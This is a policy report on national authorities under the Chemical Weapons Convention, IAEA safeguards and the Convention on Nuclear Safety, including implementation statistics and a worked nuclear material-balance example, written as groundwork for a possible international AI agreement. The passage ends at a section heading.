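# National authorities as a minimum condition of treaty membership, and what a national AI authority would need

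## What treaties mean by a national authority

A national authority is a state body that a government names to a treaty organisation as its point of contact and, under some treaties, as the body that carries out the treaty at home. Such bodies exist for chemical weapons, nuclear material, nuclear power stations, civil aviation and infectious disease. They range from one or two ministry officials who pass messages to and from an organisation abroad to regulators that license power stations and can shut them down. An international agreement on advanced AI would probably need something similar, since companies do most of what it would regulate: operating large data centres, carrying out large training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and developing the most capable models. In this report, "covered activity" means whatever such an agreement regulates.

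### Why a treaty organisation needs a body inside each state

Treaties bind governments. A company that makes solvents, or a university laboratory that keeps a little uranium, generally has no duty to an international organisation until a domestic law creates one. Lawyers call such a law implementing legislation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and controls chemicals that could be used to make them, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, points out that the treaty's checks cover private chemical businesses as well as government facilities, which is why so much depends on measures inside each state. A new member has 30 days to declare its relevant chemicals and facilities, and it must make further declarations every year. Private firms hold the figures, so someone with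 legal backing has to demand them, check them, put them in the right form and send them on. India's government gave much the same reason for creating its own authority. Its statement, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, refers to data that someone must compile continuously and to deadline from industrial units "scattered all over the country".

Governments must also respond to messages from the OPCW and other members, sometimes at short notice. Any member of the Convention may request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory to settle a suspicion of cheating. The head of the OPCW's secretariat (its permanent staff) has to give the inspected state only 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the border. A member that another member asks to clear up a doubt has at most ten days to answer. A government that first has to work out who is responsible will have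 trouble meeting either deadline.

Governments are also divided into many offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) notes that an education ministry may oversee nuclear research at universities while another ministry regulates uranium mines, and the state may have to report on both. Chemical weapons involve even more offices, including customs, police, health, industry and defence. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) therefore treats the national body mainly as a coordinator, and warns against regarding it as the only body that implements the treaty. A secretariat abroad cannot follow up with a dozen ministries in each of nearly two hundred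 countries, so it needs one office in each country to do that.

### Four levels of demand

Treaties and their accompanying guidance set very different standards for a national authority. These standards can be sorted into four levels: a point of contact, a national authority for liaison, a working national system, and a regulator with guaranteed powers and independence.

A point of contact is a named person or office that receives and sends messages. Some treaties call it a "focal point", and it need not have any legal powers. The IAEA guidance, which is not legally binding, lists "an effective communication mechanism, including a point of contact" among the elements that a state's legal framework for safeguards must address. A state that has named a point of contact has made sure that someone will answer messages, but it may have done nothing else.

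The Chemical Weapons Convention goes a step further. Under Article VII, each member must "designate or establish a National Authority to serve as the national focal point" for liaison with the OPCW and with other members. Despite its title, this body is still close to a bare point of contact, but the state names it in order to fulfil its obligations under the treaty, so it has some connection with carrying the treaty out. The state may pick an existing department or create a new agency, and it decides on size, structure and mandate. According to the OPCW, one or two people inside a ministry can be enough for a state with no chemical weapons and little or no chemical industry to declare.

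Safeguards agreements with the IAEA start with the work a state must do, rather than the office that does it. The model text obliges each state to set up and maintain a "system of accounting for and control of" all nuclear material under safeguards. This system, usually abbreviated SSAC, covers the rules, records, reports and bodies by which a state tracks its nuclear material. The body that runs it and deals with the IAEA is the state or regional authority responsible for safeguards, or SRA. Specialists long used "SSAC" for both, and the IAEA introduced the second term to end the confusion. The difference matters for any treaty that might borrow the model, because a state could have an SRA and still have no reliable figures for its uranium. Requiring a system also gives outsiders something to test, since the IAEA compares the state's findings with its own independent measurements.

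The most demanding wording concerns nuclear power stations. Under Article 8 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), each member must have a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Article 7 supplies the powers that a member's legal framework must contain:

- a system of licences, with a ban on running a nuclear installation without one
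- inspection and assessment, to find out whether operators keep to the rules
- enforcement, up to suspending or revoking a licence

Article 8 also requires members to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This separation is a large part of functional independence, which is an authority's ability to decide without direction from those it oversees or from bodies that promote the industry. The article does not specify where in the government the regulator sits, and the treaty does not define "adequate" or "effective".

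Stricter requirements for a national authority don't necessarily make it more likely that anyone will notice a failure to meet them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has the strongest wording on national authorities, but it provides for no international inspectors. Its members report on what they have done and discuss one another's reports in confidential debates, at meetings no more than three years apart. The preamble describes the treaty as an "incentive" convention and a commitment to principles rather than detailed standards. Safeguards agreements contain much less about the quality of the national body, but IAEA inspectors measure the material on site.

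### Naming, empowering and resourcing

To have a working national authority, a government must do three things, and different parts of the government usually do them.

The state must first formally designate the body, which a foreign ministry can generally do by letter. It must also give the body legal powers to require records from companies, enter premises, refuse licences and bring prosecutions, or make sure that another body has those powers. This generally requires legislation, and so the involvement of a parliament. Finally, the state must give the body staff and money, which whoever controls the budget must decide on each year. A state may designate a body without completing the other two steps.

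Many more members of the chemical weapons treaty have named a national authority than have passed full legislation to support one. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the treaty's 193 members had named a National Authority by 31 July 2025, but only 130 had legislation covering all the basic measures the OPCW looks for in every member, such as controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions and penalties. At least 62 states therefore had a named authority but had reported incomplete legislation or none. The figures are self-reported, and where a state did not reply, the OPCW generally kept its earlier entry. The true gap may be somewhat wider or narrower, but such errors are unlikely to account for all of it.

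The OPCW's list of basic measures has seven items, including the establishment of a National Authority, but none concerns the size of the authority's staff or budget. A state could therefore meet every item with an authority that consists of one overworked official. A few states told the OPCW that they had trouble even assessing their own progress because they had too few people, lost them too often and kept poor institutional records. The OPCW's earlier framework states that a National Authority needs money, staff and knowledge to be effective, but gives no figure for any of them.

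The IAEA's guidance also treats passing laws, granting legal authority to an SRA, designing the accounting system and creating a point of contact as separate actions, which states may take in different orders. A state might therefore have a point of contact years before its inspectors have a right to enter any site.

The provisions quoted above differ in which of the three acts they cover.

| Provision | Naming a body | Legal powers | Staff and money |
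|---|---|---|---|
| Point of contact, in IAEA guidance | Yes | None needed | No mention |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Yes | The state must pass laws, but the article lists no powers for the National Authority | No mention |
| Model safeguards agreement, paragraph 7 | No body named; a system must operate | Only by implication | Only by implication |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Articles 7 and 8 | Yes | Licensing, inspection, enforcement | "Adequate" |

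The requirements in the two middle rows are nearly opposite. A state can satisfy the wording of the chemical weapons provision on National Authorities by naming a body that does very little, but a state with a safeguards agreement is in breach if the accounts are missing, whichever body it names.

### Precondition, duty or price of a benefit

A requirement to have a national authority can also have one of three kinds of legal status, and much imprecise talk about "conditions of membership" comes from confusing them.

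A treaty can make a national authority a precondition of membership, in which case a state must have one in place before it joins, and somebody must have the right to check this and refuse entry. It can instead make the authority a duty that starts on joining, so that a member without one is in breach. Or it can make the authority a condition of a particular benefit, so that a state without one remains a member but does not get, for example, a vote, a trading right or a lighter inspection regime.

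The Chemical Weapons Convention and IAEA safeguards agreements create duties for states that join, but neither bars a state that has no national authority from joining. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states write laws to implement treaties, explains that the Convention binds a state once it has ratified or acceded, and that the state must then carry out the requirements. The state must notify the OPCW of its National Authority when the Convention enters into force for it, and its first declarations are due 30 days later, so a prudent government will have prepared well in advance. But nobody checks beforehand, and a lack of preparation does not delay membership. Somalia, the only member that has still not named an authority, remains a member, and the Convention provides that no state shall lose its membership of the OPCW.

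The nuclear case is similar. Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must maintain an accounting system, even if it has so little nuclear material that most of the detailed procedures are on hold. The agreement creates this duty, so meeting it cannot be a condition of getting the agreement. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and that the IAEA was running a programme, COMPASS, to help states strengthen their accounting systems and the state or regional authorities responsible for safeguards. States would need much less of this help if they had to have a capable system before joining. The report also counts three states that remain members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, although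 they had yet to bring into force the safeguards agreement it requires of them.

Even the Convention on Nuclear Safety, despite its language about resources and separation, is open to accession by all states. The treaty could not take effect until 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with at least one reactor that had already run, but no individual state had to meet that condition to join.

The clearest example in these treaties of a benefit that depends on meeting an obligation concerns money. A member of the OPCW that falls two full years behind with its contributions keeps its seat but loses its vote, unless the other members accept that the failure was beyond its control. Drafters could tie a vote to a functioning authority in the same way. Safeguards agreements offer a closer example, in which the benefit can vary with the quality of the state's system. The IAEA must take "due account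 of the technical effectiveness of the State's system" when it verifies, and must avoid needlessly duplicating the state's own accounting. A state with good accounts can thus hope for less disruption at its plants, which gives it a reason to improve its accounting apart from the threat of exclusion.

What an outsider can conclude from a state's membership depends on whether the treaty makes a national authority a condition of joining or only a duty of members. If a state had to show a working authority before it could join, membership would be evidence that it once had one, provided somebody competent had checked. Where the authority is only a duty, membership is evidence of a promise. A notice of designation is evidence of slightly more, because it shows that the government has chosen an authority and reported its name. How much can the other members infer from that about whether the authority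 can find the covered activity, inspect it and stop it?

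## National Authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nearly every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has named a National Authority, and each year the OPCW publishes what else members report having done to implement the treaty. These reports provide an unusually good record of how much naming an authority achieves.

### What Article VII requires

Article VII, paragraph 4 requires each member to have a National Authority and to give notice of its name "at the time that this Convention enters into force for it". For a state that joins today, the Convention enters into force 30 days after the state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession, so its government has that long to choose a body and submit the name.

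Paragraph 1 requires members to adopt the measures they need to carry out the Convention. These measures must forbid people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do, back the ban with criminal penalties, and extend those penalties to the state's own nationals abroad. Paragraph 5 requires members to tell the OPCW which legislative and administrative measures they have taken. Neither paragraph sets a deadline. Paragraph 1 leaves each state to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", and some parliaments have taken more than twenty years.

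The treaty connects these duties only loosely. Paragraph 4 lets a state designate a National Authority without passing a law under paragraph 1, and it does not give the Authority the powers that such a law might create.

As VERTIC explains, Article VI also requires members to ensure that people make, hold, trade and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes, so members have to oversee companies that have nothing to do with weapons. Most of a National Authority's routine work comes from this duty.

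### A year's work

The British authority reports on its work to Parliament every year. It sits within the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, not the defence or foreign ministry, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The 1996 Act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information on request and to let OPCW inspectors onto their sites. Anyone who wants to make, possess or use the most dangerous chemicals also needs a licence.

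A firm's reporting duties depend on which of the Convention's three lists, called Schedules, its chemicals appear on. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider civilian uses, and industry often makes those on Schedule 3 in large quantities. A further category covers plants that produce more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of some compounds.

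The authority's calendar follows the treaty's deadlines. Figures for the previous year are due in The Hague within 90 days of the year's end, or by 31 March, and the British authority sent its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025. Forecasts for the coming year are due at the start of October for Schedule 1 facilities and at the start of November for plants that handle Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The authority sent both early, in August and September. It also reported on Britain's chemical weapons defence programme and on old munitions that people still dig up.

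To fill in these forms, the authority deals with about 350 organisations a year through a secure online database. Few of them are large chemical plants, so an authority that contacted only the obvious plants would miss most of the organisations it needs information from. In 2025, 253 organisations supplied figures on smaller quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which the authority adds up into national totals. Only nine submitted declarations for Schedule 2 activities above the reporting thresholds, none did for Schedule 3, and one did for Schedule 1. Another 66 declarations covered the production of ordinary organic chemicals.

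Members report trade in chemicals on all three lists, and must notify the OPCW before any Schedule 1 transfer. Britain had one such transfer in 2025. Its authority also tracks 11 organisations that received individual Schedule 1 licences that year, two of which are allowed to produce the chemicals. These licences help keep the national stock below the treaty's ceiling of one tonne. A unit in a different ministry, the Department for Business and Trade, issues export licences, so even a well-equipped authority depends on other parts of government for some of its information.

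The OPCW then checks the declarations on site. Britain received five routine inspections in 2025. Three were at organic chemical plants, and inspectors took samples for analysis during one of them. The other two were at the Porton Down defence laboratory, which houses the country's small Schedule 1 facility and a store of old chemical weapons. Officials from a National Authority normally escort the inspectors, but a site's owner could still refuse them entry if the law allowed it. The OPCW therefore expects domestic law to guarantee access, including for challenge inspections, and to require operators and their staff to help.

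It also expects the law to protect confidential information. A declaration can reveal how much of a chemical a company makes and where, so companies have good reason to withhold this information if competitors might see it. By July 2025, 127 members had reported full legal protection and nine had reported partial protection.

The department's annual report does not include the authority's staff numbers or budget, and the OPCW's yearly overview does not include them for any member. The best available guide to what an authority needs is therefore its workload, which in Britain was about 350 organisations, five inspections and a handful of licences over the year.

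Other governments divide the work differently. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes the State Department the National Authority, while the Commerce Department collects declarations from industry under its own regulations. This lets the diplomats concentrate on liaison, but the figures have to pass between departments. The scale of the work also varies between countries. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) has seven columns for the kinds of information a member may declare. For 2024, the United States filled in all seven, Kenya two and Seychelles one.

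### From the action plan to the present

In the Convention's first years, many governments neglected the domestic measures it required. By 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, only about a third of members reported laws that covered all the key areas. That October the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, adopted an action plan (C-8/DEC.16). The plan set a target of November 2005 for completing the necessary measures and asked governments to send the OPCW the full text of their laws.

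Many members missed the target, and the Conference returned to the subject repeatedly. In December 2009, in decision C-14/DEC.12, it urged states that still had no National Authority to name one and reaffirmed that all members must legislate. It also established the annual status reports that now make it possible to follow progress. The Conference threatened no penalty in the decision and relied mainly on publicity and offers of help.

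In 2013 the members agreed on a new yardstick, because they considered the old criteria obsolete and ineffective. It consists of seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has neither chemical weapons nor any plant it must declare:

- definitions of the treaty's main terms
- controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports
- prohibitions on the activities the treaty bans
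- penalties for breaking the law
- application of the criminal law to nationals abroad
- a legal basis for issuing more detailed regulations
- the establishment of a National Authority

States with declarable plants need more, such as legal access for inspectors and a duty on companies to report production.

The figures have improved slowly since then. *Status of the OPCW's Contribution to Global Anti-Terrorism Efforts* (OPCW, 2026) contains a more recent count of laws than the OPCW's July 2025 overview.

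| Members reporting | 2013 | July 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law covering all initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 | 131 |
| Law covering some of them | 35 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| No law, or no information | 47 | 29 | 27 | 26 |

The count in the first row rose by 24 states in about twelve and a half years, or just under two a year. At that rate, adding the remaining 62 members would take more than thirty years. This is an extrapolation, and the later cases could be easier or harder than the earlier ones, but the recent figures show no sign of a faster pace.

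Members have done much better at naming an authority, and only Somalia, out of 193, has yet to do so. Somalia joined on 28 June 2013, so by July 2025 its notice was twelve years overdue, and the OPCW was offering it help. Passing laws takes longer, partly because parliaments must also make time for other national needs. The reasons for delay listed by the OPCW include low priority, elections that bring in politicians unfamiliar with the subject, disagreement between ministries and a shortage of people able to draft the text.

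### Authorities without laws

In July 2025, 36 states had an authority but had reported only a partial law, and another 26 had an authority but had reported no law at all. Somalia, the only member without an authority, had also reported no law, bringing the total without a reported law to 27.

The gaps vary by region. All 23 members in Eastern Europe and 26 of the 29 in the Western group had laws covering every initial measure. Only 25 of 52 members in Africa and 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean did.

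An incomplete law may still contain the most important parts. The OPCW counted 153 members with full prohibitions on chemical weapons and 150 with full criminal penalties for breaking them, about 20 more than had all the initial measures. Those additional states can prosecute someone who makes a chemical weapon, even though their laws lack other measures, such as reporting on trade.

Fewer members give inspectors a legal right of entry. In July 2025, 118 members reported full provisions on access to facilities and other inspection powers, 12 reported partial ones, and the other 63 had no reported provisions. Those 63 probably include countries that inspectors have no routine reason to visit, since many members have no plant that they must declare.

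Of the 63 members whose laws did not cover all the initial measures in July 2025, only 13 had declared any relevant activity for 2024 by the end of March 2026. Two more had declared that they had nothing to report, and the other 48 do not appear in the OPCW's list of declarations. Most of them probably have little or nothing to declare. But a government without a law has no dependable way of finding out what its companies hold, so the lack of a declaration is weak evidence that a country has no relevant plants.

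Filing dates suggest that a full law makes an authority more reliable in its everyday work. Ninety members declared activities for 2024, 21 of them after the deadline of 31 March 2025. Among the 77 with full laws, 15 were late, or about one in five. Among the 13 without, six were late, or nearly half. The second group is small, and countries with weak laws also tend to have fewer officials and less money, so the law itself may not explain the difference. Lateness also varied widely, with Belgium missing the deadline by a day and Kuwait by almost a year.

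Kenya shows that a national authority can report on time without an implementing law. The OPCW listed Kenya in July 2025 as having no implementing legislation, yet it had submitted its figures for 2024 three days early, and it met the deadline again the following year. Kenyan officials could evidently obtain data somehow, perhaps through the goodwill of companies or through other laws on trade and industry. But outsiders can't judge from a punctual filing whether the figures are complete, and the authority may not know either without a law that compels companies to answer.

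Syria is a much worse case. It had a National Authority throughout the years when, according to the OPCW, its first declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. OPCW investigators have attributed chemical attacks to its armed forces in four reports. The authority belonged to the government that was hiding the weapons, so no improvement in its staff or legal powers would have made its declarations trustworthy.

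The new government that took power in December 2024 has been far more cooperative, but its National Authority has faced a different problem. In January 2026 OPCW staff and officials from the authority travelled to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. When they arrived the cylinders were gone, and the officials said they did not know where. The next day the Syrian authorities stated that someone had removed the cylinders in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, and they opened an investigation. The authority served as a point of contact as the treaty intends, and its officials were present and answered questions, but it had no control over the material.

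### How far to trust the figures

The OPCW partly checks what governments report about their laws. Each year it sends members a questionnaire, reviews the answers, and asks about any that conflict with earlier ones. It also examines the legal texts it has, and by July 2025, 159 members had supplied some or all of theirs. These reviews do check what the law says, but not whether anyone enforces it.

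Many members do not answer the OPCW's yearly questionnaire. In 2025, 136 of 193 members replied, the second-highest number ever and up from 53 in 2015. Only nine of the 27 states with no reported law replied, compared with about three-quarters of the rest. Allowing for Somalia, at least 17 states with a named authority but no reported law did not reply. This is a poor sign, whatever the explanation in each country, because liaison with the OPCW is the one job that paragraph 4 gives a National Authority.

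Some of the entries the OPCW has carried over from earlier years are very old. Its information on Equatorial Guinea, which it lists as having no law, dates from 2007. The entries for Kiribati and Niue, both listed as having full laws, date from 2010. A state may since have passed a law without reporting it, or its once adequate law may have fallen out of date.

In 2019 the members added several groups of nerve agents to Schedule 1, including the Novichok agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 members had brought the change into domestic law or had laws that adopted it automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. The OPCW listed 130 members as having laws on all the initial measures, so at least 48 of those had not completed the update or had not reported doing so. A law that refers directly to the treaty's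 list can change along with it, but a law that contains its own copy may need an amendment each time the list changes.

Even a willing authority may not know what its country's law contains. A number of governments told the OPCW that they had no full overview of their domestic rules on chemical weapons. The OPCW blames poor coordination, since ministries may pass a relevant law or regulation without informing the National Authority. Staff turnover makes this worse, because a new official may send a less complete answer than the previous year's even though the law has not changed.

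Some trends in the statistics also seem to reflect changes in reporting rather than in law. The number of members with full provisions for initial declarations by industry fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. It is very unlikely that 18 parliaments repealed such provisions, and a stricter reading of the replies is a more likely cause.

Unreported laws are unlikely to explain why more states have authorities than laws, because 25 of the 27 states with no reported law had told the OPCW they were drafting one. The count of 192 authorities is more reliable than the count of laws because it is a count of notifications to the OPCW, and the treaty requires the notification itself.

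### Help for weak authorities

Members that fall short can get help from the OPCW. The Convention directs the OPCW's Technical Secretariat to give members technical assistance and evaluation, according to the OPCW's *National Implementation Measures (Article VII)* (2015). A government with no law can start from the OPCW's model legislation and send the OPCW its draft for comments. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW's lawyers commented on draft or existing laws from six states, held joint review sessions with officials from Namibia and from Sao Tome and Principe, and brought together 23 African states that lacked complete laws.

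Even a weak authority can matter a good deal at this stage, because it usually prepares the draft law, brings the ministries together and tries to get the bill onto the parliamentary agenda. That is an argument for naming one before the law exists. The Marshall Islands joined the Convention in 2004 and still had no implementing law in the summer of 2025. That July, the OPCW invited a delegation that included three members of parliament to its headquarters to go through the remaining questions about their draft bill. The country adopted the law in September, 21 years after it joined. The bill was already well advanced, so the visit doesn't fully explain its adoption, but it brought together people who would vote on the law and people who could explain it.

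Some other countries told the OPCW that their drafts had been stuck for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia had given up on theirs and planned to start again.

The OPCW also pairs experienced National Authorities with weaker ones. Under its mentorship programme, officials visit each other's offices and discuss how to organise an authority, write a law, prepare for inspections and track trade in chemicals. In the year to July 2025, India worked with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. The OPCW expects "noticeable advancements" but has not published a measure of the results. Guatemala filed its next annual declaration on time, after filing the previous one six weeks late, but a single filing is little evidence of the programme's effect. Guatemala's law still covered only some of the initial measures when the OPCW last listed it in July 2025.

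## National systems of accounting for nuclear material

IAEA inspectors compare a state's nuclear accounts with what they find on site, so a government whose accounting system exists in name only is much more likely to be caught than one whose chemical weapons authority is idle.

### What the model agreement requires

The usual starting point for a safeguards agreement is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires the state to maintain a national accounting system, called an SSAC, and requires that the IAEA be able to verify that system's findings. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make "full use" of the national system in its own checks.

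Paragraph 32 describes what the system should contain. The state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas. Each is a plant, or part of one, where people can measure everything that enters and leaves and can also determine the stock inside. The IAEA's guidance for states compares the arrangement to a bank's accounts for its depositors. For these areas the state must provide, as appropriate:

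- a way to measure what each area receives, produces, ships, loses and holds
- estimates of how accurate those measurements are
- procedures for reviewing differences between a sender's figure and a receiver's
- procedures for taking a physical inventory, which means establishing what is actually there
- procedures for evaluating stocks and losses that nobody has measured
- records and reports for each area
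- checks that people are following the accounting procedures correctly
- procedures for reporting to the IAEA

Other paragraphs require measurements to meet the latest international standards or be equally good, and operators to keep their records for at least five years.

Paragraph 32 describes work that people must be able to do, whereas the OPCW's seven initial measures mostly describe what a country's law should contain. The paragraph sets no minimum for staff or money, but a country with a fuel plant can't take a physical inventory or estimate measurement errors without trained people and instruments.

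### What the responsible authority does

Most of the measuring happens at companies, universities and hospitals. Their records, instruments and software all belong to the SSAC, and so does the SRA, the authority that oversees them. According to the IAEA guidance, the SRA has three functions:

- It controls nuclear activities in the state, which includes keeping track of all nuclear material there and of imports and exports.
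- It gives the IAEA correct and complete information, on time, about the material and the places that hold it.
- It gets IAEA inspectors into those places and helps to resolve any questions or inconsistencies they raise.

Like a chemical weapons authority, an SRA needs legal powers to obtain figures from companies and guarantee access to their sites. National law usually names the authority and grants its powers, and the authority then writes the detailed regulations. The guidance also recommends "legally enforceable" channels between the SRA and other ministries, so that a report does not depend on another department's goodwill.

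The SRA has more to do in a state with an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to information and places. It must also gather information on uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, plans for nuclear development and some research that involves no nuclear material. By the end of June 2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's 2025 report on safeguards.

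States can share some of this work. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency for nuclear accounting, and the European Commission runs a regional system for EU countries. Each state still needs its own officials, because a regional authority may handle the main safeguards agreement while a national office handles the additional protocol.

### A worked material balance

Nuclear accounting depends on a simple calculation. In this example, which uses illustrative figures, an imaginary plant makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium powder, and its operator closes the books once a year.

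| Item | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, from last year's physical inventory | 5,000 |
| Plus receipts | 2,400 |
| Minus shipments | 2,310 |
| Stock that should be there, according to the books | 5,090 |
| Minus closing stock, from this year's physical inventory | 5,083 |
| Material unaccounted for | 7 |

The seven-kilogram gap in the last line does not show that anyone has taken uranium, because powder collects inside pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. The operator therefore has to estimate how large a gap measurement error alone could produce.

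Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 3 kg for each of the two stock figures and 2 kg for each of the two flows, and that the four errors are independent. The combined error is then √(3² + 2² + 2² + 3²), or about 5.1 kg. A gap of 7 kg is about 1.4 times this combined error. If errors follow a bell curve, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one year in six. A gap of 25 kg would be nearly five times the combined error, and the operator would have to find an explanation other than chance.

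The result can also be negative, which means the plant seems to hold more material than its records show. That deserves attention too, since it may result from a faulty scale or an unrecorded delivery.

How much a gap in the accounts matters depends on the material. Seven kilograms of low-enriched uranium would need much more enrichment to be useful in a bomb, while the same amount of plutonium would be close to the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a first nuclear weapon. Some materials also need much less processing than others before they can go into a weapon, and a balance that closes once a year could reveal their loss eleven months too late. The IAEA therefore sets different goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of different materials.

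One important weakness of the method is that measurement error grows with the amount of material. If a plant handled a hundred times as much uranium with the same relative accuracy, its combined error would be about 510 kg, and someone could remove a large amount without producing a suspicious gap. Better instruments help, but inspectors also rely on cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material between counts.

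The other weakness is that a balance covers only material that has entered the books. If a lorry brought an extra 50 kg to the plant and took it away before the physical inventory, and nobody recorded either trip, the result would still be 7 kg. The accounts would be consistent but incomplete. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, affirmed that the IAEA had the right and the duty to check for completeness as well as correctness. The IAEA's tools for finding undeclared material were limited, so in 1997 the Board approved the model additional protocol to strengthen them.

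This kind of accounting works because uranium that enters a plant must either leave it or stay there. It could also work for AI chips, which are physical objects that people can count, but not for trained models, since anyone with access to a model can copy it without removing the original.

### From the operator to the IAEA

The operator of the imaginary plant now sends its figures to the SRA. The SRA checks them for errors and omissions, converts them to the format agreed with the IAEA and submits them. It can also compare them with other operators' figures. If the fuel plant reports shipping 2,310 kg to a customer and the customer reports receiving 2,300 kg, the SRA has a 10 kg difference to investigate, which neither company could resolve from its own books.

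Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) shows how much work this involves in a country with a large nuclear industry. According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, the country has 67 material balance areas, not counting more than 130 small holders, such as universities and small businesses, which can apply for lighter reporting. Operators report changes in their stock every month and submit a material balance and a physical inventory list every year. In 2025, ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports containing about 500,000 lines of data, or about 2,000 lines per working day, far more than officials could check without good software.

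ONR also carried out 20 on-site inspections in 2025, comparing operators' records with their reports and design information with the actual buildings. In two cases, inspectors found shortcomings that called for improvement. ONR also assessed 11 sets of documents from operators and found gaps in two, both of them plans for how an operator would account for and control its material. These problems were few, but they arose in a country with decades of experience, so a new authority should expect to find more.

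Accurate site records can still differ from the reports that the IAEA receives. In Britain the two do not fully match, because domestic rules and Britain's agreement with the IAEA have different reporting requirements. ONR has been helping the IAEA to understand the differences. Governments could avoid some of these discrepancies by basing their domestic reporting rules on the international format from the start.

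ONR's report, like the British one on chemical weapons, does not include staff numbers. Britain's legal position is unusual because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it accepts safeguards voluntarily, and the IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect from those Britain makes available. In 2025 the IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four facilities on two sites. ONR had to prepare the operators for them and sometimes accompany the inspectors.

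IAEA analysts check the reports for consistency and compare them with inspection results and other information, including satellite images and trade data. They also routinely conduct a statistical evaluation of the material balance for every plant that handles material in loose form, such as powder or liquid, and has a stock or throughput of more than one significant quantity. For the imaginary fuel plant, they would ask whether measurement error could plausibly explain the 7 kg and whether the IAEA's own samples support the operator's figures.

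### Why the IAEA also measures for itself

An SRA can catch careless or dishonest companies, but it belongs to the government whose promise the IAEA is checking. Suppose the government itself removes 50 kg of uranium from the fuel plant. The true closing stock is now 5,033 kg, but officials tell the operator to report 5,083 kg. The balance still shows a gap of 7 kg, all the documents agree, and the SRA approves the accounts. Only an outsider who measures the stock has a good chance of noticing.

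Paragraph 7 therefore requires the IAEA to make "independent measurements and observations". To check the detailed figures the national system supplies, inspectors might weigh a random selection of containers and send samples to a laboratory, which can make a false inventory risky without a full recount. They don't have to repeat all of the SRA's work, and the IAEA guidance mentions random checks of a national authority's findings as one way to avoid duplication.

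The IAEA can rely on national work much more in some states than in others. An older IAEA article describes the original idea as a national organisation in each state that would lay the foundations for international safeguards, but notes that the effectiveness of these systems may "differ widely". Carrying out the same number of inspections in every country would waste effort in some and miss problems in others.

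Paragraph 81(b) of the model agreement accordingly makes the quality of the national system one of the criteria for the number, length and intensity of routine inspections. The relevant points are:

- how far operators are functionally independent of the national accounting system
- how far the state has put the measures in paragraph 32 into practice
- how promptly it reports
- how well its reports agree with the IAEA's own findings
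- how much material is unaccounted for, and how accurately the state knows that amount

Functional independence matters because a company that ran the national accounts could conceal its own losses. Separating the company from the SRA makes that harder, but it does much less to protect against a government that gives orders to both, so the IAEA still needs to take its own measurements. Paragraph 81(b) addresses only independence from operators, not independence from government.

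Most of these points can also be measured, for example by whether reports arrive on time and agree with the inspectors' results. A government that improves its system can show the improvement in its record, without having to persuade the IAEA that its officials are competent.

The reward is limited because paragraph 81 also takes account of the type of material and the nature of a state's nuclear industry. The IAEA now estimates how long a state would need to obtain weapons material by each available route, and devotes more effort to routes that are short or involve sensitive material. It classes a route of two years or less as "near term" and one of five years or more as "long term". A country with separated plutonium and excellent accounts will therefore receive much closer attention than a country with a few grams of uranium and poor accounts.

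National records cannot replace inspectors' access, because a past declaration does little to show where nuclear material is now. Iran had declared 440 kg of highly enriched uranium before military attacks struck its nuclear facilities in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had still not been able to return to the affected facilities and could no longer say with confidence where the material was or what condition it was in. In its statement to the Board that June, the EU (2026) blamed "Iran's persistent lack of cooperation" and noted that the IAEA had drawn no safeguards conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The fighting had also made inspections harder, and the IAEA halted all its fieldwork in Iran in February 2026 because of it.

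### States with little or no nuclear material

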